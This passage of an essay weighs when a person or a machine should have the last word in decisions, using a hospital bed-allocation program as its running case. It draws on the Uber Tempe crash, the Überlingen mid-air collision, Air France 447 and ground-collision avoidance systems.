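But somebody chose to install a lift that learns. Matthias concedes in a note that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate point. That point is the more important one for the bed service. The board could not have foreseen D's death, but it can explain why it bought a program that places patients one at a time. However, the board, the supplier and the analyst can each blame the others, and giving one person the last word appears to solve this problem.

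The claim that machines cannot be held accountable is the least disputed of the four. A program can print its reasons, perhaps more fully than a tired officer could, but it faces no consequences if those reasons are bad.

The weakest premise in the argument for always giving a person the last word is that it gives them control. Matthias considers having an expert check every result of a program that looks for cancer cells in lung biopsies, but rejects the idea because the program is meant for places that have no expert. He adds that nobody would need the machine if every machine had an expert beside it. That goes too far, since an expert can benefit from a second opinion, but a checker without expertise has very little control.

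In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how such a checker can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone because they protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish does not think this happens after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated that it had given no dose. By the time the press reported this, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software, and nobody could plausibly blame the technicians.

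### The driver and the company in Tempe

Elish expected self-driving cars to create moral crumple zones. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so a person had the last word. The US transport safety board (NTSB) reconstructs the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

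| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 to 1 | Vasquez looks down towards her phone. |
| 5.6 | The car's system detects Herzberg. It labels her by turns a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and ignores her earlier positions with each new label, so it never predicts her path correctly. |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a bend. From here, an attentive driver would normally see Herzberg. |
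| 1.2 | The system recognises that a collision is imminent but holds back the brakes for one second, in case the alarm is false or Vasquez takes over. |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up. |
| 0.2 | The pause ends. Uber's engineers had designed the system not to brake at its limit merely to soften a crash that it could no longer prevent. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer. |

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Vasquez therefore had control over the car that she did not use. Her phone records show that she was streaming video throughout the trip. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that, according to her lawyers, the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on another phone.

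Uber's engineers and managers had control too. They had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar might interfere with theirs. They had installed cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. About five months before the crash, they had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. The NTSB, which does not assign blame, named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed the company's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

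Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Sheila Polk, a prosecutor from another Arizona county, reviewed the case because the local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, in a short letter that gives no reasons. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Her lawyer had argued that Uber shared the blame because it had left her alone in the car.

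Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented the death and was neglecting her main task. But the outcome still counts against the argument from answerability, because having the last word made her the easiest person to prosecute, whether or not she had the most control. The engineers who wrote the braking rule and the managers who removed the second operator also had control over whether Herzberg lived.

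The braking rule also shows that waiting for a person can do harm. During the one-second pause, the car covered 17 to 20 metres. A rough calculation suggests that it would have hit Herzberg at about 20 mph instead of 39 if it had braked at the system's limit as soon as it recognised the danger.

The argument still supports a duty to match responsibility with control. A person held responsible for a decision needs the time, information and means to decide differently, and those who design the decision process should be responsible for its design.

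### Mistakes that the machine cannot see

A person might still deserve the last word simply because the decisions turn out better. This argument has three premises.

1. Every machine makes some mistakes that it cannot detect.
2. People can detect some of these mistakes because they know things that the machine does not.
3. People with the last word will correct more mistakes than they add.

A second machine might detect mistakes that the first cannot. Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, re-created the Tempe crash with a dummy pushing a bicycle. An ordinary Volvo of the same model, with its own emergency braking switched on, either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it. Uber later changed its radar frequencies so that the Volvo's braking could stay on. But a backup machine covers only the failures that somebody anticipated. If a hospital ward floods, for example,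 a second bed program will have no record of it until someone enters it.

People can also misread a situation that a machine is handling correctly. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. As Elish recounts, the automatic system started extra pumps, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut the pumps off. More than a third of the core melted. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Better instruments would have helped, but people in a control room learn almost everything from the machine they are supposed to correct. The officer at the bed desk is better placed to correct the machine because they can telephone a ward to check.

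People cannot always take over when a machine stops. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected because it could not work without them. The two junior pilots, who had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, needed to lower the nose, but one of them kept raising it. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people aboard.

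Accidents are a biased sample, because disaster reports leave out crews that take over smoothly from a failed autopilot. To find out whether people correct more mistakes than they add, researchers have to count both, as in the override condition, and the results differ from task to task. The argument can therefore justify giving people the last word only on tasks where they correct more mistakes than they add.

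### A hearing for the people affected

The argument from legitimacy is about how an organisation treats people, regardless of the results. Its premises are that an organisation owes a hearing to anyone its decision could seriously harm, that a hearing means little unless the listener can recognise an unforeseen reason and change the decision because of it, and that only a person can do this.

Patients might reply that they would rather live than have a hearing. If a machine's allocation saves more of them, more will die if it is delayed to hear objections. This is a good reply when everyone agrees on the aim, but at the bed desk they don't. Patient A would have had a bed under the urgency rule and can fairly ask why the service chose a different rule.

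The claim that only a person can hear reasons is harder to defend than it used to be. A language model can take in a plea made in ordinary words, restate it accurately and propose a different plan. Defenders can answer that hearing a reason includes taking responsibility for how one responds to it, which a machine cannot do. That answer makes the argument from legitimacy depend on the argument from answerability. For small matters, such as a parking fine, many people might accept having a machine hear their case if they could turn to a person afterwards.

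Even if a person must be the one to hear those affected, the hearing need not come at the end of every decision. The officer who approves a list in forty seconds has the last word but hears nobody. A doctor who takes calls from the wards and can reverse a transfer would give patients more of a hearing, even if the program settled every case that nobody challenged. The GDPR's right to contest certain automated decisions works in a similar way.

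### Two instructions near Lake Constance

Some decisions leave no time for a hearing, or even to reconsider. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was working at two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone system.

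Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they would meet. It first issues a traffic advisory, after which pilots should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre. About 35 seconds before the aircraft would meet, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". The units on the two aircraft coordinate, so if one crew gets "climb", the other gets "descend".

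According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the advice to climb, but a colleague answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated the instruction and warned of traffic on the Tupolev's right, although the Boeing was coming from its left. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after TCAS gave its advice, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

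Each crew had followed its own procedures. The Tupolev's manual gave the controller priority and treated TCAS as an additional aid, while the manual of the Boeing's operator gave TCAS priority. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, had advised pilots in its 1997 training guidance to follow TCAS in such a conflict. According to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a pilot's website, pilots who had learned to use TCAS in the United States already did so. But the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the official German inquiry, found the regulations incomplete and partly contradictory. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS.

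Either the controller's instruction or TCAS could have prevented the collision. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have been about 1,100 feet below it when their paths crossed. If both crews had followed TCAS at the expected 1,500 feet a minute, they would have passed roughly 1,500 feet apart. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

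Somebody therefore had to decide in advance whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller, and there were good reasons to put TCAS first. It is in contact with both aircraft, whereas a controller does not know about a resolution advisory until a pilot reports it. TCAS also issues an advisory only when the controller's measures have not kept the aircraft far enough apart.

### The rule that followed

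ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services — Aircraft Operations*, as revised after the collision, require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre the opposite way. The same text preserves the pilot's "best judgement and full authority", which seems to weaken this requirement. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British version of the European rule, has a narrower exception. Pilots must follow the advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A stall warning, for example, takes precedence. The pilot can still refuse, but only for a reason the rule-makers specified beforehand.

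Responsibility shifts along with authority. Once an aircraft leaves its assigned path because of an advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from the other aircraft that the manoeuvre affects. The controller becomes responsible again after the crew reports resuming its original clearance or accepts a new one.

People can also be held responsible for a collision without having had the last word. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four managers of the air navigation company of negligent homicide over the Überlingen collision and acquitted four other employees. The managers had given neither of the conflicting instructions, but the BFU found that the company's management had for years tolerated one controller working alone at quiet times of night while the other rested. In Tempe, by contrast, only the person in the driving seat was criminally prosecuted.

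Some of the evidence for the rule comes from real flights. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, describes in its *ACAS Bulletin 1* five events in which a poor response to an advisory reduced safety and two in which an accurate response greatly improved it. The events show what goes wrong when pilots treat the advice as optional, but seven chosen events are not enough to establish a success rate.

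### Aircraft that pull up on their own

TCAS usually needs a pilot to carry out its advice, but the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014 takes control itself. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. It protects pilots who might not respond to a warning because they are disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious from high acceleration. By the early 2020s, its developers credited it with saving about a dozen pilots.

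The engineers designed the system first to do no harm, second not to impede the pilot, and third to avoid the ground. It therefore waits until a pilot who meant to pull up would have done so, and a conscious pilot can override it. The pilot has the last word, but the system acts if the pilot does not. Uber's car, by contrast, left the braking to a person who was not looking at the road.

Airbus airliners have a stricter arrangement, in which the flight computer, as Elish explains, overrides any command that would stall the aircraft in normal operation. Yet US regulations make the pilot in command the "final authority" on the aircraft's operation, and courts have assigned liability accordingly. On Flight 447, the stall protection ended when the airspeed readings failed, so the pilots regained full control when they were least ready for it. Any organisation that makes a machine's advice binding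 therefore needs a plan for when the machine stops providing it.

### What makes binding advice defensible

Four features make it reasonable to bind pilots to a machine's advice. The bed desk mostly lacks them.

| Feature | Avoiding a collision in the air | Allocating a bed |
|---|---|---|
| Little time | The crew has seconds, too few to check or discuss the advice | Patient D has been waiting since 18:05, and a call to the ward takes a few minutes |
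| A narrow task | Everyone agrees on the aim, which is to keep the aircraft apart | People disagree about the aim, and each rule puts a different patient first |
| A measured record | Flight recorders and radar show what the advice was, whether the crew followed it and how close the aircraft came | The program logs only transferred patients, so nobody knows whether another choice would have been better |
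| Rules set by people | An international agency and national regulators publish the rule and its exceptions | An analyst or the supplier chose the ranking rule and the cutoff, and the officer does not know whom the cutoff removes |

A shortage of time does not by itself justify letting a machine decide. The Patriot crews of 2003 had about a minute, but they worked in crowded skies with criteria that were too broad. The urgency also has to come from the task itself, because an organisation can create a shortage of time through its staffing. If the service gives its officer so many calls that she has ten seconds for each transfer, her managers could cite that limit as a reason to let the program decide.

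The Überlingen collision suggests another reason to make a machine's advice binding, since some advice works only if everyone follows it. That reason doesn't apply at the bed desk, because the program places patients one at a time. If it planned all the transfers together, an officer who changed one could spoil a plan that was best as a whole.

Some smaller parts of the work are better suited to binding advice. The program could block the transfer of a patient who needs dialysis to a hospital that doesn't offer it. Everyone agrees on the aim, a doctor can write the rule, and staff can check each block the next day. To lift the block, the officer would need a specified kind of reason, such as confirmation that the coastal hospital has borrowed a dialysis machine.

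### Ways of sharing the last word

An organisation can divide authority by type of case instead of approving everything by hand or binding everyone to the machine. In their framework for research with AI, Zheng and colleagues attach authority to particular actions, so that one participant may propose an experiment, another may approve it and a third may stop it. They would delegate routine, reversible actions widely and require stronger approval for costly ones.

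Aviation divides authority by type of alert. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 22*, a pilot must obey the controller until the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issues a resolution advisory, and must then follow the advisory. The boundary has to be easy to recognise. The same bulletin describes pilots who ignored their controllers after only a traffic advisory, when they should still have obeyed them.

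At the bed desk, the program could decide the cases in which one plan stays best even if every estimate is off by fifteen points. The officer would have made the decision on the original night, since only four points separated the plans.

A second reviewer is another option. When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, each car carried two people, one as a redundant monitor. A second reviewer helps less when both people make the same mistakes. If each misses one bad proposal in five and their misses are unrelated, only one in 25 will get past both. If both trust the same list for the same reason, as many as one in five could still get past them. A second officer at the bed desk should therefore start from the ward's notes rather than the program's ranking.

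The reviewer also needs the power to act. On the night of the Überlingen collision, a controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict and tried three times to phone Zurich. The rules required him to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside his own area, so he did not warn the aircraft directly. Zheng and colleagues note a similar weakness in teams of AI agents, where a "critic" may find a problem but lack the authority to stop the work.

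The service could also give both sides a veto, so that a transfer goes ahead only if the officer and the program both accept it. Suppose 80 of 100 possible transfers are good and 20 are bad, and that the officer and the program each accept 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, independently. Either alone would let through 72 good transfers and four bad ones. Together they would let through about 65 good transfers and one bad one. The second veto stops about three bad transfers but also about seven good ones, so it is worthwhile only if a bad transfer does more than twice as much harm as a good one does good.

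Vetoes suit decisions in which doing nothing is safe. Pausing a road test of self-driving cars, for example, endangers nobody. After the Tempe crash, Uber let any employee of its self-driving division request a suspension of testing, though a request is weaker than a veto. Doing nothing is fatal when two aircraft are on a collision course, and leaving an intensive-care bed empty can harm a patient who needs it.

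With a right of appeal, the machine's decision stands unless someone appeals to a person who can change it. This adds the most legitimacy and takes little staff time if few people appeal. It works only if those affected know about the decision and can still get it reversed. Patient E's doctor does not know that the program removed the request, and an appeal the next morning would be too late if the patient died overnight.

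The bed service would probably do best to divide the decisions between the program and the officer. The program would compare whole plans, decide the clear cases and notify every ward of the result, including refusals. The officer would decide the close cases and any that a ward doctor challenged before the ambulance left. With fewer cases, she would have minutes for each. The service would still have to test this arrangement by counting her correct and harmful overrides.

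### Who may change the arrangement

Anyone who can rewrite these rules can also take the last word away from someone. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat reassigning a task or changing an approval rule as an action that itself needs an authorised person. Shariff argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) that AI agents shift power in an organisation to whoever controls the agents' objectives and permissions. The framework is an untested proposal by an independent researcher, but the Tempe crash fits this claim.

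Uber's staff changed who or what could prevent a crash when they switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and removed the second operator. Arizona did not require them to get permission for either change. Less than three weeks before the crash, the governor had ordered companies testing cars with nobody inside to give the state a written statement about safety and legal compliance, but this did not apply to Uber because its cars had an operator. After the crash, the company made its safety and training teams independent of the teams that developed and tested the system.

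At the bed desk, such changes could look like routine maintenance, even though each would take authority from the officer. The analyst could raise the cutoff from ten points to twenty in an afternoon, which would have removed patient A as well on the original night. The supplier could alter the survival estimates in an update, or a manager could give the officer more calls.

The three arguments for human authority are more convincing for setting the rules than for deciding a single transfer. The people who set the rules have weeks instead of seconds, can ask for evidence, and can listen to ward doctors and former patients. The board can also name who must answer for the result. It should therefore have people set the rules even if it lets the program decide individual cases. It should also publish each rule change and require the agreement of someone who gains nothing from faster approvals.

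Taking authority back from the program should be easier than giving it more, because an officer who suspects a malfunction cannot wait for a board meeting. But she should suspend the program for everyone at the same time and, if possible, between cases rather than during one. The Tupolev's crew did neither when it set the machine's advice aside in the middle of an encounter, while the other crew was still relying on it.
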